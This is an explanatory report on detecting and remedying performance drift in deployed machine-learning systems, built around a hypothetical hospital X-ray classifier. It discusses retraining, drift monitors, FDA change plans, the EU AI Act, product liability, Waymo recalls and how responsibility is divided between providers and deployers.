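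The amount of local data limits what retraining can do. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested a tool that predicts whether people will depend on others for everyday activities such as washing and dressing. Its developers had built it using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In a different population of nursing-home residents, some of its models did little better than chance at predicting dependency months ahead. Adapting the models to the new population recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, but the size of the recovery depended on how much local data was available.

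Retraining can do harm when the model's own use has altered the data. Suppose the hospital has another model that predicts which pneumonia patients will deteriorate, and it gives early treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Without early treatment, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign deteriorate. The model flags all of them, the doctors treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version estimates the risk for patients with the sign at 10% and stops flagging them. Of the next 100 such patients, 40 deteriorate. After another retraining on those records, the model would flag these patients again.

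A monitor would have contributed to this mistake. The model predicted 40 cases and only 10 occurred, so the monitor would have reported a deviation that was really the benefit of treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly points out that a loss of discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) after deployment may indicate that the model has helped. A model can also remain accurate while its use harms patients. The article cites earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues on when performance stabilizes over successive updates, and by Liley and colleagues on how such updates affect patients' outcomes.

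The invented figures show how the harm can arise but not how often it does. Studies that replay old records can't measure how often it happens, because their predictions never influenced anyone's treatment. *Open questions and research gaps* reports that most studies of performance over time have used research or registry data rather than models in live use. Before retraining, the hospital should at least record which patients received treatment because of a prediction. It then has to estimate what would have happened to those patients without treatment, which is harder than fitting a model to the outcomes.

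The X-ray classifier is less exposed to this effect, because treating a patient afterwards doesn't change what was on the scan. But its use can distort the labels. If doctors order confirmatory tests mainly when the classifier reports a finding, many of the pneumonias it misses will enter the records as healthy lungs, and a classifier retrained on those records would learn to miss similar cases.

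### Automatic adaptation and its monitoring

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, without labels. One method, TENT, adjusts the model on each batch of new inputs to make its predictions more confident. This can help with a moderate shift, such as noisier images. But a model can also become more confident by giving the same answer to every input, and researchers have documented cases in which accuracy fell almost to zero without warning. Schirmer and colleagues therefore regard adaptation as a way to postpone retraining and combine it with a monitor.

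Since there are no labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest probability. Call a case uncertain if this value is above a threshold and confident otherwise. Then

$$\text{errors} = \text{uncertain} - \text{uncertain but right} + \text{confident but wrong},$$

where each term is a share of all cases. Only the share of uncertain cases is observable in use. Schirmer and colleagues assume that any growth in the "uncertain but right" share since the original test is no larger than the present "confident but wrong" share. It follows that, for classification errors,

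$$\text{errors now} \;\ge\; \text{uncertain now} - \text{uncertain but right in the original test}.$$

The monitor averages the right-hand side over time and applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to it.

Suppose that the X-ray classifier was uncertain about 6% of the test scans and right about two thirds of those, or 4% of all scans. If it is now uncertain about 14%, and the share it is uncertain but right about has not grown, the error rate should be at least 10%. But the new scans might only make it less confident. If it is uncertain but right about 12% of them, uncertain and wrong about 2%, and confidently wrong about 1%, the true error rate is 3% and the alarm is false. If the classifier instead becomes confidently wrong, the share of uncertain scans need not rise, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

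In experiments, the assumption mostly held. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually added noise to ImageNet photographs, TENT delayed the rise of the error rate past the limit but did not prevent it. The alarm went off only slightly later than that of a monitor that had the true labels. Under the strongest noise, it went off within 25 steps for each of the four adaptation methods they tested. It did not go off on unaltered photographs or on satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit.

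Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately made a model collapse by letting TENT update it in steps that were much too large. After a few updates the model put every photograph in the same category, and the monitor detected the violation shortly afterwards. The monitor could have missed the violation, because it relies on the failing model's output. It worked partly because they kept 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and used them to choose a new uncertainty threshold after each update. A fixed threshold would have become meaningless as TENT made the model more confident.

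With methods that adapt only the model's final layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal, and the alarm failed even under severe shifts. The alarm worked better when it instead used the distance between an input and the model's typical example of a category. A hospital would have to know which signal suits its model, and it needs labels from the period of use to check the assumption behind either signal. It should therefore still confirm the findings for a small random sample of scans.

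### Behaviour outside the intended domain

Some deviations take a system outside its operational design domain before anyone can intervene. What matters then is whether its performance declines gradually or collapses. The Munich racing team reports that many algorithms are prone to complete failure when conditions violate their assumptions only slightly. It gives hard constraints as an example, and its own car illustrates the problem. The steering software tried to keep the car within 1 metre of the planned path, and at high speed in Indianapolis the deviation reached 1.03 metres. In simplified form, a hard constraint on the deviation $d$ requires the software to

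$$\text{minimise } J \quad \text{subject to } |d| \le 1,$$

where $J$ is the cost of a plan. If the car is already 1.03 metres away, no plan satisfies the constraint at the current moment, so the calculation has no solution and may return no steering command. A soft constraint allows a violation $s$ and charges for it:

$$\text{minimise } J + \rho s^2 \quad \text{subject to } |d| \le 1 + s,\; s \ge 0.$$

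A solution now exists at 1.03 metres, and a large $\rho$ makes the software steer firmly back towards the path. Betz and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their car, whose controller became much more aggressive beyond 1 metre. Their path planner used the same idea for collisions. If every path passed too close to another car, it chose the one that would get the car out of the danger zone fastest.

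Soft constraints don't help if the software's estimate of its surroundings is wrong. In the Las Vegas final, a 200-millisecond delay in processing the laser sensor's data caused the software to lose track of the overtaking car and predict a nonexistent car in its own path. The software planned a swerve around it, using acceleration limits that were valid in the banked turns but not on the straight, and its own car spun. The team had known about each of these weaknesses and accepted it as a compromise. A hospital that judges each small deviation separately could likewise overlook their combined effect.

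The team's experience in Indianapolis also suggests how to extend a domain. Its simulation used data from warm tyres, which work best at 80–100°C, but the tyres reached no more than 50°C on the track. The simulated speed limit was therefore unreliable, so the team raised the speed on the track in small steps. This is one team's account of its own car, and it doesn't compare versions with hard and soft constraints. Still, the failure it describes follows from the mathematics, and medical software can have the same weakness. If an input check rejects every scan with an average brightness below 0.30, and a new scanner produces scans at 0.29, the check will reject every scan from that scanner. A softer rule would send these scans to a radiologist with the classifier's answer and report how many there were.

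Leahy and colleagues add that the stated domain may be wrong. Engineers need to determine whether the system has left its domain or they described the domain badly, because restoring the old conditions helps only in the first case.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A remedy that changes a medical device may need a regulator's approval, which can take longer than the deviation lasts. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers obtain approval for planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

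- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from each.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

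The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without the new application they would normally require, as long as it follows the protocol. The provider of the X-ray classifier might be allowed to retrain it on portable scans if the new version misclassifies at most 10% of portable scans and 2.5% of routine ones. The guidance recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

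If a retrained version made errors on 12% of portable scans, the provider could not release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan does not list, or that the manufacturer makes without following the protocol, will probably need a new application. A change to the plan itself generally will too. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can then seize it or go to court. The FDA is also willing to consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go and discuss them with the agency first.

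These details come from the December 2024 edition. According to the National Law Review, the FDA issued the current final guidance on 18 August 2025. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA still asks for the planned changes, the methods and an assessment of the changes' impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA seeks comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

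A change control plan suits scheduled and foreseeable deviations. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so it can't include a general permission to fix whatever goes wrong. Permission to retrain also doesn't determine when retraining is necessary. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that a separate FDA draft recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance and respond to changes. In that draft, the FDA also recognises that a change such as data drift does not always endanger patients.

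### Testing again and restating the guarantee

After a remedy, the provider's old figures describe a system that no longer exists. Organisations may overlook this because the alarm has stopped and the problem seems to be over. Suppose that retraining lowers the error rate on portable scans from 20% to 10% but raises it on routine scans from 2% to 3%. During the epidemic, the overall error rate falls from 7.4% to

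$$0.70 \times 3\% + 0.30 \times 10\% = 5.1\%.$$

This is a clear improvement but still above the 4.9% limit. When the epidemic ends and the share of portable scans returns to 5%, the retrained classifier will err on about 3.4% of scans, while the old one would err on 2.9%. The retrained classifier is better only while more than about 9% of scans are portable. An overall error rate measured during the epidemic is not enough to work this out.

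The new test needs scans that played no part in the retraining. If the provider retrains on the confirmed scans that triggered the alarm, which are the obvious choice, it can't also use them to show that the new version works. Testing several versions also makes it more likely that an unsuitable one passes. If the provider tests five retrained models that aren't good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 25%. A final test of only the chosen version, on fresh data, avoids this.

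After updating a model, the provider also has to certify the new weights and recalculate the conformal threshold, because the scores have changed. The monitor needs a new baseline, or it will compare the new model with the old model's error rate. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that manufacturers update the device's labelling, where appropriate, with a summary of its current performance and a description of the data behind the change. Leahy and colleagues would go further and have autonomous systems assess how far a change has weakened their original verification, then alert their users. They recognise that someone would then have to verify the part of the system that does this.

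Even a remedy that leaves the model unchanged changes what the provider can claim. Once radiologists read all the portable scans, the claim that the classifier errs on 2.9% of scans when 5% are portable no longer describes how the classifier is used. The provider could instead claim that it errs on 2% of routine scans from the tested makes of scanner. The hospital's overall error rate of 2.3% depends on the radiologists' error rate of 2.9%. The hospital would have to measure the radiologists' rate on portable scans during an epidemic, when they have the least time for each scan.

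## Who should remedy a deviation

Moving portable scans to radiologists, retraining the classifier and testing the new version all take time and money, and the provider and the hospital may each expect the other to do the work. There are good arguments for assigning the work to either one, and for dividing it. The researchers who develop guarantees may also bear some responsibility, since a buyer who understood a guarantee's limits might have avoided the problem.

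Remedying a deviation involves stopping the harm, preferably within a day; correcting the cause, which may take months; and bearing the cost, including compensation for injured patients. One organisation need not do all three, and an argument about who should do one may not apply to another.

### The case for the provider

The provider can change the model because it has the weights and the training data, and it knows how it calculated the certificates and the conformal threshold. A hospital that bought a finished product usually can't retrain it, even with many confirmed findings.

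The provider also has many customers, so one correction can serve all of them. Suppose the provider would need 600 hours to retrain the classifier to read portable scans as well as a radiologist does. During a 30-day epidemic, the hospital can instead pass its 60 portable scans a day to radiologists, which takes 4 hours a day, or 120 hours in total. For one hospital, this takes a fifth of the time that retraining would. But if 20 hospitals have the same epidemic, their radiologists spend a total of 2,400 hours, four times as long as retraining would take.

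If hospitals share their results, a provider with many customers can also compare error rates across them, which no single hospital can do. A rise at one hospital out of 20 suggests a local cause, while a rise at all 20 in the week after an update suggests that the update is the cause. A provider that has to pay for deviations also has a reason to test on more kinds of scan before the sale.

The drawback is that a provider who pays for everything leaves the hospital with little financial reason to be careful. Passing the portable scans to radiologists lowers the error rate from 7.4% to 2.3%, which avoids about 10 errors a day. At 200 minutes per error, this is worth about 34 hours a day and costs 4. If the hospital bears a share $s$ of the harm $h$ and its precaution costs $c$, it gains from acting only if

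$$s\,h > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{c}{h} = \frac{4}{34} \approx 12\%.$$

A hospital that bears none of the cost of errors still has professional reasons to act, but no financial ones. The provider might also respond to unlimited responsibility by charging more, or by narrowing the operational design domain until it excludes many of the scans the hospital bought the classifier for.

### The case for the deployer

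The hospital can detect a deviation and respond to it sooner than the provider can. It plans its own equipment changes, and its scanner records show a new mix of scans on the first day. It controls how its doctors use the classifier, so it can act the same morning, whereas the provider must first request data and analyse it. The hospital also benefits from using the classifier, so it seems fair to expect it to bear some of the risk.

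However, monitoring is expensive for each hospital to do alone. As calculated earlier, a hospital would need confirmed findings for 400 scans to measure an error rate of 7.4% to within 2.6 percentage points. Twenty hospitals working separately would need 8,000 in total. If the deviation had the same cause and size everywhere, 400 scans drawn from all the hospitals would give the same precision. A small hospital may also have nobody who can interpret the results.

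The hospital also has mixed incentives. The classifier saves its radiologists 800 minutes a day whether or not the error rate has risen, while patients suffer much of the harm and may never learn that the classifier misread their scans. A hospital that looks for errors may find grounds for claims against itself.

### Dividing responsibility by control

A third possibility is to make each party responsible for the assumptions it controls. The provider would be responsible for the weights, the confidence bounds behind the certificates and the independence of the test scans. The hospital would be responsible for its scanners, its settings and its radiologists' definitions of the findings. Each would pay for failures it could have prevented, which gives both a reason to prevent them. The suitability filter described earlier divides the work similarly, since the provider builds the test and the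 user supplies a representative sample.

Of the two-party arrangements, this one has the best incentives, but it depends on finding out which assumption failed. Three years of data on the student-risk model were not enough to fully separate overfitting from changes in student behaviour. The duty to stop the harm can't depend on the cause, because patients would then be at risk until the parties agreed on it.

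Some deviations also have two causes that no calculation can separate. The rise of 4.5 percentage points during the epidemic is the product of the change in the mix and the difference between the two error rates:

$$(30\% - 5\%) \times (20\% - 2\%) = 4.5\%.$$

The hospital's mix supplied the first factor and the provider's classifier the second. If either had been zero, there would have been no rise, so each party can truthfully blame the other for all of it. They can avoid this argument by negotiating a boundary in advance. Suppose the provider answers for any share of portable scans up to 10%, the limit its 3.8% bound assumes, and the hospital answers for anything above that. Then 0.9 points of the rise fall to the provider and 3.6 to the hospital.

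Other assumptions are outside either party's control. The scanner's manufacturer may change its image processing, or a new disease may appear. A contract that divides responsibility by control needs a default rule for these cases.

### What researchers owe

The last answer places part of the responsibility on the people who invent and publish guarantees. Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that users' expectations are not the certification community's responsibility, because researchers currently develop certification methods for technical users, and later work can make them easier to use and ready for wider adoption.

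Cullen and colleagues accept that basic research is valuable but reply that this doesn't excuse poor communication. Technical users need to know the guarantees' limits, particularly in industries that rely on these models. Managers and other non-specialists may also read the word "guarantee" without knowing what it excludes, and then rely on it too much. Cullen and colleagues expect the need for clear explanations to grow as the methods spread.

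The reply is persuasive mainly because stating assumptions plainly takes researchers so little effort. A researcher who has written a proof knows which assumptions it uses and can list them in a paragraph, while a hospital would have to hire someone to reconstruct them. Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to put certified radii in context, because a radius of 2 in some norm could contain every other image in a dataset or none of them.

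Cullen and colleagues observe that publishing conventions favour improvements on the best previous result, so researchers gain little from explaining where a method stops working. They also point out that academics rarely have access to the frameworks that organisations use to manage security risks, which makes it hard to study how certificates would fit into them. A paper that explains a method's limits clearly can help prevent a deviation, but only if the provider passes those limits on to the hospital, and it can't stop a faulty classifier that is already in use.

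### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act turns much of this into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main high-risk duties. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* shows, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* placed medical devices in the later group in May 2026, before the final vote. If the final law keeps them there, the later date applies to the X-ray classifier.

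The provider must first inform users. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires instructions that give the level of robustness a user can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For the X-ray classifier, this would seem to include the 20% error rate on portable scans. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to disclose such information voluntarily, while Article 13 legally requires it of the company that sells the system.

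The system must also work as described. The European Commission's *Article 15*, in its April 2026 wording, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life cycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its environment, for example through a backup plan.

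Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. Article 15, for example, supplies only one of the three parts of the definition of robustness given earlier. It requires accuracy and robustness to stay consistent, but it does not say under which changes or within what tolerance, so a rise from 2.9% to 3.4% might or might not count as inconsistent. The article leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage, and Nolte and colleagues intend their analysis to inform that work.

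The European Commission's *Article 72*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance after the sale and throughout its lifetime. The Omnibus left this basic duty unchanged, but the amended paragraph requires the Commission to adopt guidance, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. Companies with Annex III systems will have as little as three months between the guidance and the start of their main duties. A provider that already monitors its product under medical-device law can add the new elements to its existing plan, if this protects people equally well.

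The starting date of Article 72 itself is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Article 72 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

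As a deployer, the hospital also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, in the wording of May 2026. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. It must report any serious incident to the provider immediately. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to death or serious damage to health, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*.

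"Reason to consider" appears to be a lower standard than a statistical test with a 5% limit on false alarms, so a hospital that waited for the test to raise an alarm might already have broken the law. The duty to suspend may also go further than is medically best. During the epidemic, the hospital would do better to pass only the portable scans to radiologists, as the earlier figures showed. But Article 26 requires it to suspend the use of "that system", which, read literally, might not allow a partial suspension.

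The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months is long enough for most pneumonias, but if a doctor discovers after a year that the classifier missed an early tumour, a hospital that kept the logs only for the minimum period could no longer reconstruct what happened.

The provider is responsible for correcting the cause. Under Article 20 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*), a provider that has reason to consider that its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform deployers where applicable. The Act thus comes close to making each party responsible for what it controls, but it doesn't require the hospital to wait until the cause is known before acting.

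A hospital can also become a provider. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* also includes changing a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Fine-tuning on the hospital's own scans might be a substantial modification, since it can greatly alter the model's robustness. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this, so a hospital should settle the question with the provider before retraining the model.

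### Who compensates an injured patient

The articles above determine who must act, but a patient whose pneumonia went untreated also needs to know whom to sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products. Under it, software counts as a product and an AI provider as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old directive continues to cover earlier ones.

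As the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains, a claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, give machine learning as an example of such complexity.

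A deviation usually appears after the sale, and a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did so too. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from one of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related digital service
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

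A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises the component or change in question, or if it can supply software updates. The provider of the X-ray classifier would therefore normally keep control after the sale. A contract can't limit the provider's liability to patients.

The scope of the rule on missing updates is uncertain. The article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which seems to cover a provider that does nothing when the patients have changed and retraining would restore the classifier's accuracy. But the recital that explains the rule is mainly about security vulnerabilities, so a provider could argue for a narrower reading. The same recital notes that the directive creates no obligation to supply updates. On the broader reading, then, the provider may still decline to retrain the model, but it can't defend itself by pointing out that the defect arose late.

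The directive's recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A statement about portable scans in the instructions would therefore help a careful hospital, but it would not necessarily protect the provider from a patient's claim.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital can't use it to recover the cost of radiologists' extra hours. It has to rely on its contract with the provider or on national law. Under national law, a patient may also have a claim against the hospital, for instance if it ignored an alarm.

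### The American consultation

In the United States, the FDA has asked for advice on the subject but has not proposed rules. It issued its request on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions. The FDA asked what should trigger a closer assessment, how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance, and how they combine expert review with automated monitoring. Comments were open until 1 December 2025, and the request stated that it was not draft or final guidance.

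Manufacturers replied that they already have suitable procedures. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which argued against new frameworks only for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed existing duties to collect feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet requirements and make improvements. The endoscope maker Olympus added that manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints.

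These controls give manufacturers a legal framework for responding to problems, and using it avoids duplicate paperwork. But complaints are a poor way to discover a shift. At 200 scans a day, the epidemic raises daily errors from about 6 to about 15. Each one looks like an ordinary misreading, and most doctors see only a few. Someone has to count errors in a known number of scans to notice that the rate has more than doubled. A manufacturer can do this within its existing quality system, so the industry groups may be right that a separate framework is unnecessary. But it doesn't follow that manufacturers already measure error rates this way.

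The American Hospital Association, whose members use these devices, asked for the FDA's adverse event reporting form to include risks specific to AI, such as model drift. Manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, but the form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Neither proposal settles who should pay for the confirmed findings that would reveal the drift.

### The rules applied to three versions of the example

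Suppose first that the hospital replaces its fixed X-ray machines with a make that the provider never tested, and the classifier's error rate on routine scans rises from 2% to 8%. The hospital chose the scanners and controls the input data, so it should have arranged a test before using the new machines. If the instructions permit only the tested makes, it has also failed to follow them. It must stop using the classifier on the new scans, and it has a weak case for asking the provider to pay for new tests. Buying a scanner doesn't modify the classifier, so the hospital probably doesn't become a provider.

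The provider may still be responsible. Hospitals routinely replace scanners, so the instructions should cover this foreseeable change. A patient could also sue the provider under the European Union's directive, because courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of other products likely to be used with the classifier. The weakness may have existed on the day of the sale, in which case the provider couldn't argue that the defect arose later. If the product is defective, the hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient. The provider might have to pay first and then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

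Now suppose that the scanners stay the same, but the provider's update raises the error rate on routine scans from 2% to 5%. The overall rate becomes

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 20\% \approx 5.8\%,$$

which is above the 4.9% limit. The provider made the change and can reverse it, so it should correct the classifier, inform its customers and bear the cost. It can't use the late appearance of the defect as a defence, since its own update caused it. In the United States, if the provider made the update under a change control plan, the FDA would also want to know whether the new version met the plan's acceptance criteria. The hospital still has to monitor and suspend the classifier, because it may notice the fault first. If the provider supplies a security update and the hospital leaves it uninstalled, the recitals suggest that the provider isn't liable for damage that the update would have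 prevented. It isn't certain that this also applies to an update that corrects accuracy.

An update could also change which law applies. Under the new directive, a product that someone substantially modifies and then makes available counts as a new product. If the provider substantially updates a 2025 classifier in 2027, the directive would probably apply to the updated version.

The hardest case is a deviation that neither the provider nor the hospital could have foreseen, such as a new lung disease for which the classifier labels most early cases "no finding". Their duties to act don't depend on fault. The hospital must suspend the classifier once it has reason to consider that the classifier may present a risk, and a provider that becomes aware of such a risk must investigate immediately. It is harder to judge whether the classifier also fails to conform to the Act, because Article 15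 contains no tolerance.

Compensation is uncertain too. A manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible did not allow anyone to discover the defect, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. The first patients whose disease the classifier misses might therefore receive nothing under the directive. The provider's defence weakens once doctors publish reports of the problem. According to the recitals, the relevant period is when the product was within the manufacturer's control, and the provider can still supply updates. But the article also mentions the time of the sale, which a provider would no doubt emphasise. Member states may exclude this defence for some products, so the outcome could differ between countries.

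For this third version, it makes sense for the hospital to stop using the classifier, because it can do so at once, and for the provider to investigate, because it can compare results from many hospitals. The contract should determine how they share the cost. Neither party could have prevented the deviation, so incentives matter less to that split than which party can better absorb or insure the loss.

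### A recall of a deployed fleet

A recall by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, is an example of a remedy when one company is both provider and deployer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights had stopped flashing or the bus had retracted its stop arm, which extends from its side to stop traffic.

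The fault came from an update dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the driving software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated cars that were correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars moved on. The feature had worked acceptably only with the old predictions, so testing the new component alone might not have revealed the fault.

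Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It installed the correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It later formally recalled 3,067 systems. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

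This supports having the provider remedy deviations, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it had all the data and needed nobody's permission to install the correction. A provider of X-ray classifiers would have to persuade each hospital to install one. NHTSA also opened an inquiry on 17 October, before Waymo decided to release the correction, so it is unclear how much Waymo would have done without outside pressure.

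The correction didn't end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board had not yet determined the cause, but the known facts point to a different failure from the one Waymo corrected. A hospital that relies on radiologists as a fallback has a similar weakness, because radiologists also make mistakes.

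Waymo responded faster to another problem by restricting where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars slowed down but did not stop for a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of such floods. The recall covered 3,791 systems. Narrowing the domain took less than a day, while correcting the software took weeks in the first case, and in the second Waymo was still developing a permanent correction in early May. This difference in speed is a good reason to assign the two jobs separately, even when the same company does both.

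### Dividing responsibility after an incident

When several organisations run a system together, they need a way to decide afterwards which of them failed. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes one for autonomous cyber defence, in which software agents respond to attacks by isolating computers or blocking accounts. It adapts the idea of an operational design domain from driverless cars. The organisation that uses an agent declares in advance which equipment the agent may act on, when, by what means, and how sensitive the data involved may be.

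For each organisation involved, the method records its role, authority and duties, and the evidence it must keep. After an incident, investigators use these records to find which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The deployer is responsible for a faulty domain declaration, missing logs or safety updates it did not apply. The vendor is responsible for unsafe model updates, and an infrastructure provider is responsible for evidence it failed to deliver.

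Kang and colleagues express the deployer's part as a score:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{outside the domain}] + \beta\,(1 - P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{due-care conditions broken}].$$

Each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $P_{\text{int}}$ is the probability that a qualified person could have intervened in time, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are policy choices. The due-care conditions include tamper-evident logs, independent tests and regular drills in overriding the agent.

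In one of their scenarios, an agent sees a server renaming large numbers of files, concludes that an attack is under way and isolates the server. The activity is an approved data migration, and customers lose access to a service. The logs are complete, a person could have intervened and the action is reversible, but the declared domain did not allow for the migration. The deployer therefore receives most of the score, because it hadn't told the agent about the migration. The review also finds fault with the supplier and the infrastructure provider. The case resembles a hospital installing new scanners without telling the people responsible for the classifier.

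The result depends heavily on the weights. If the due-care conditions hold and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, an action outside the domain with a $P_{\text{int}}$ of 0.9 scores 1.1, and one inside the domain with a $P_{\text{int}}$ of 0.4 scores 0.6, so the first counts more heavily against the deployer. If $\alpha$ is 0.25 instead, the scores are 0.35 and 0.6, and the order reverses. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that each sector would have to calibrate the weights using data from real operations.

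A deployer could also benefit under the formula from declaring a very broad domain, because fewer actions would then fall outside it. The requirement for independent tests within the declared domain counteracts this only if the tests cover all of it. For the X-ray classifier, this would mean testing portable scans as thoroughly as routine ones before including them.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to two invented scenarios and have not tested it in a working organisation. They designed it for cyber defence, so its use in hospitals would need separate justification. They also state that the score is not a formula for damages and that meeting the due-care conditions does not automatically give legal immunity. A provider and a hospital could still borrow its most practical feature by agreeing before an incident what evidence each must keep.
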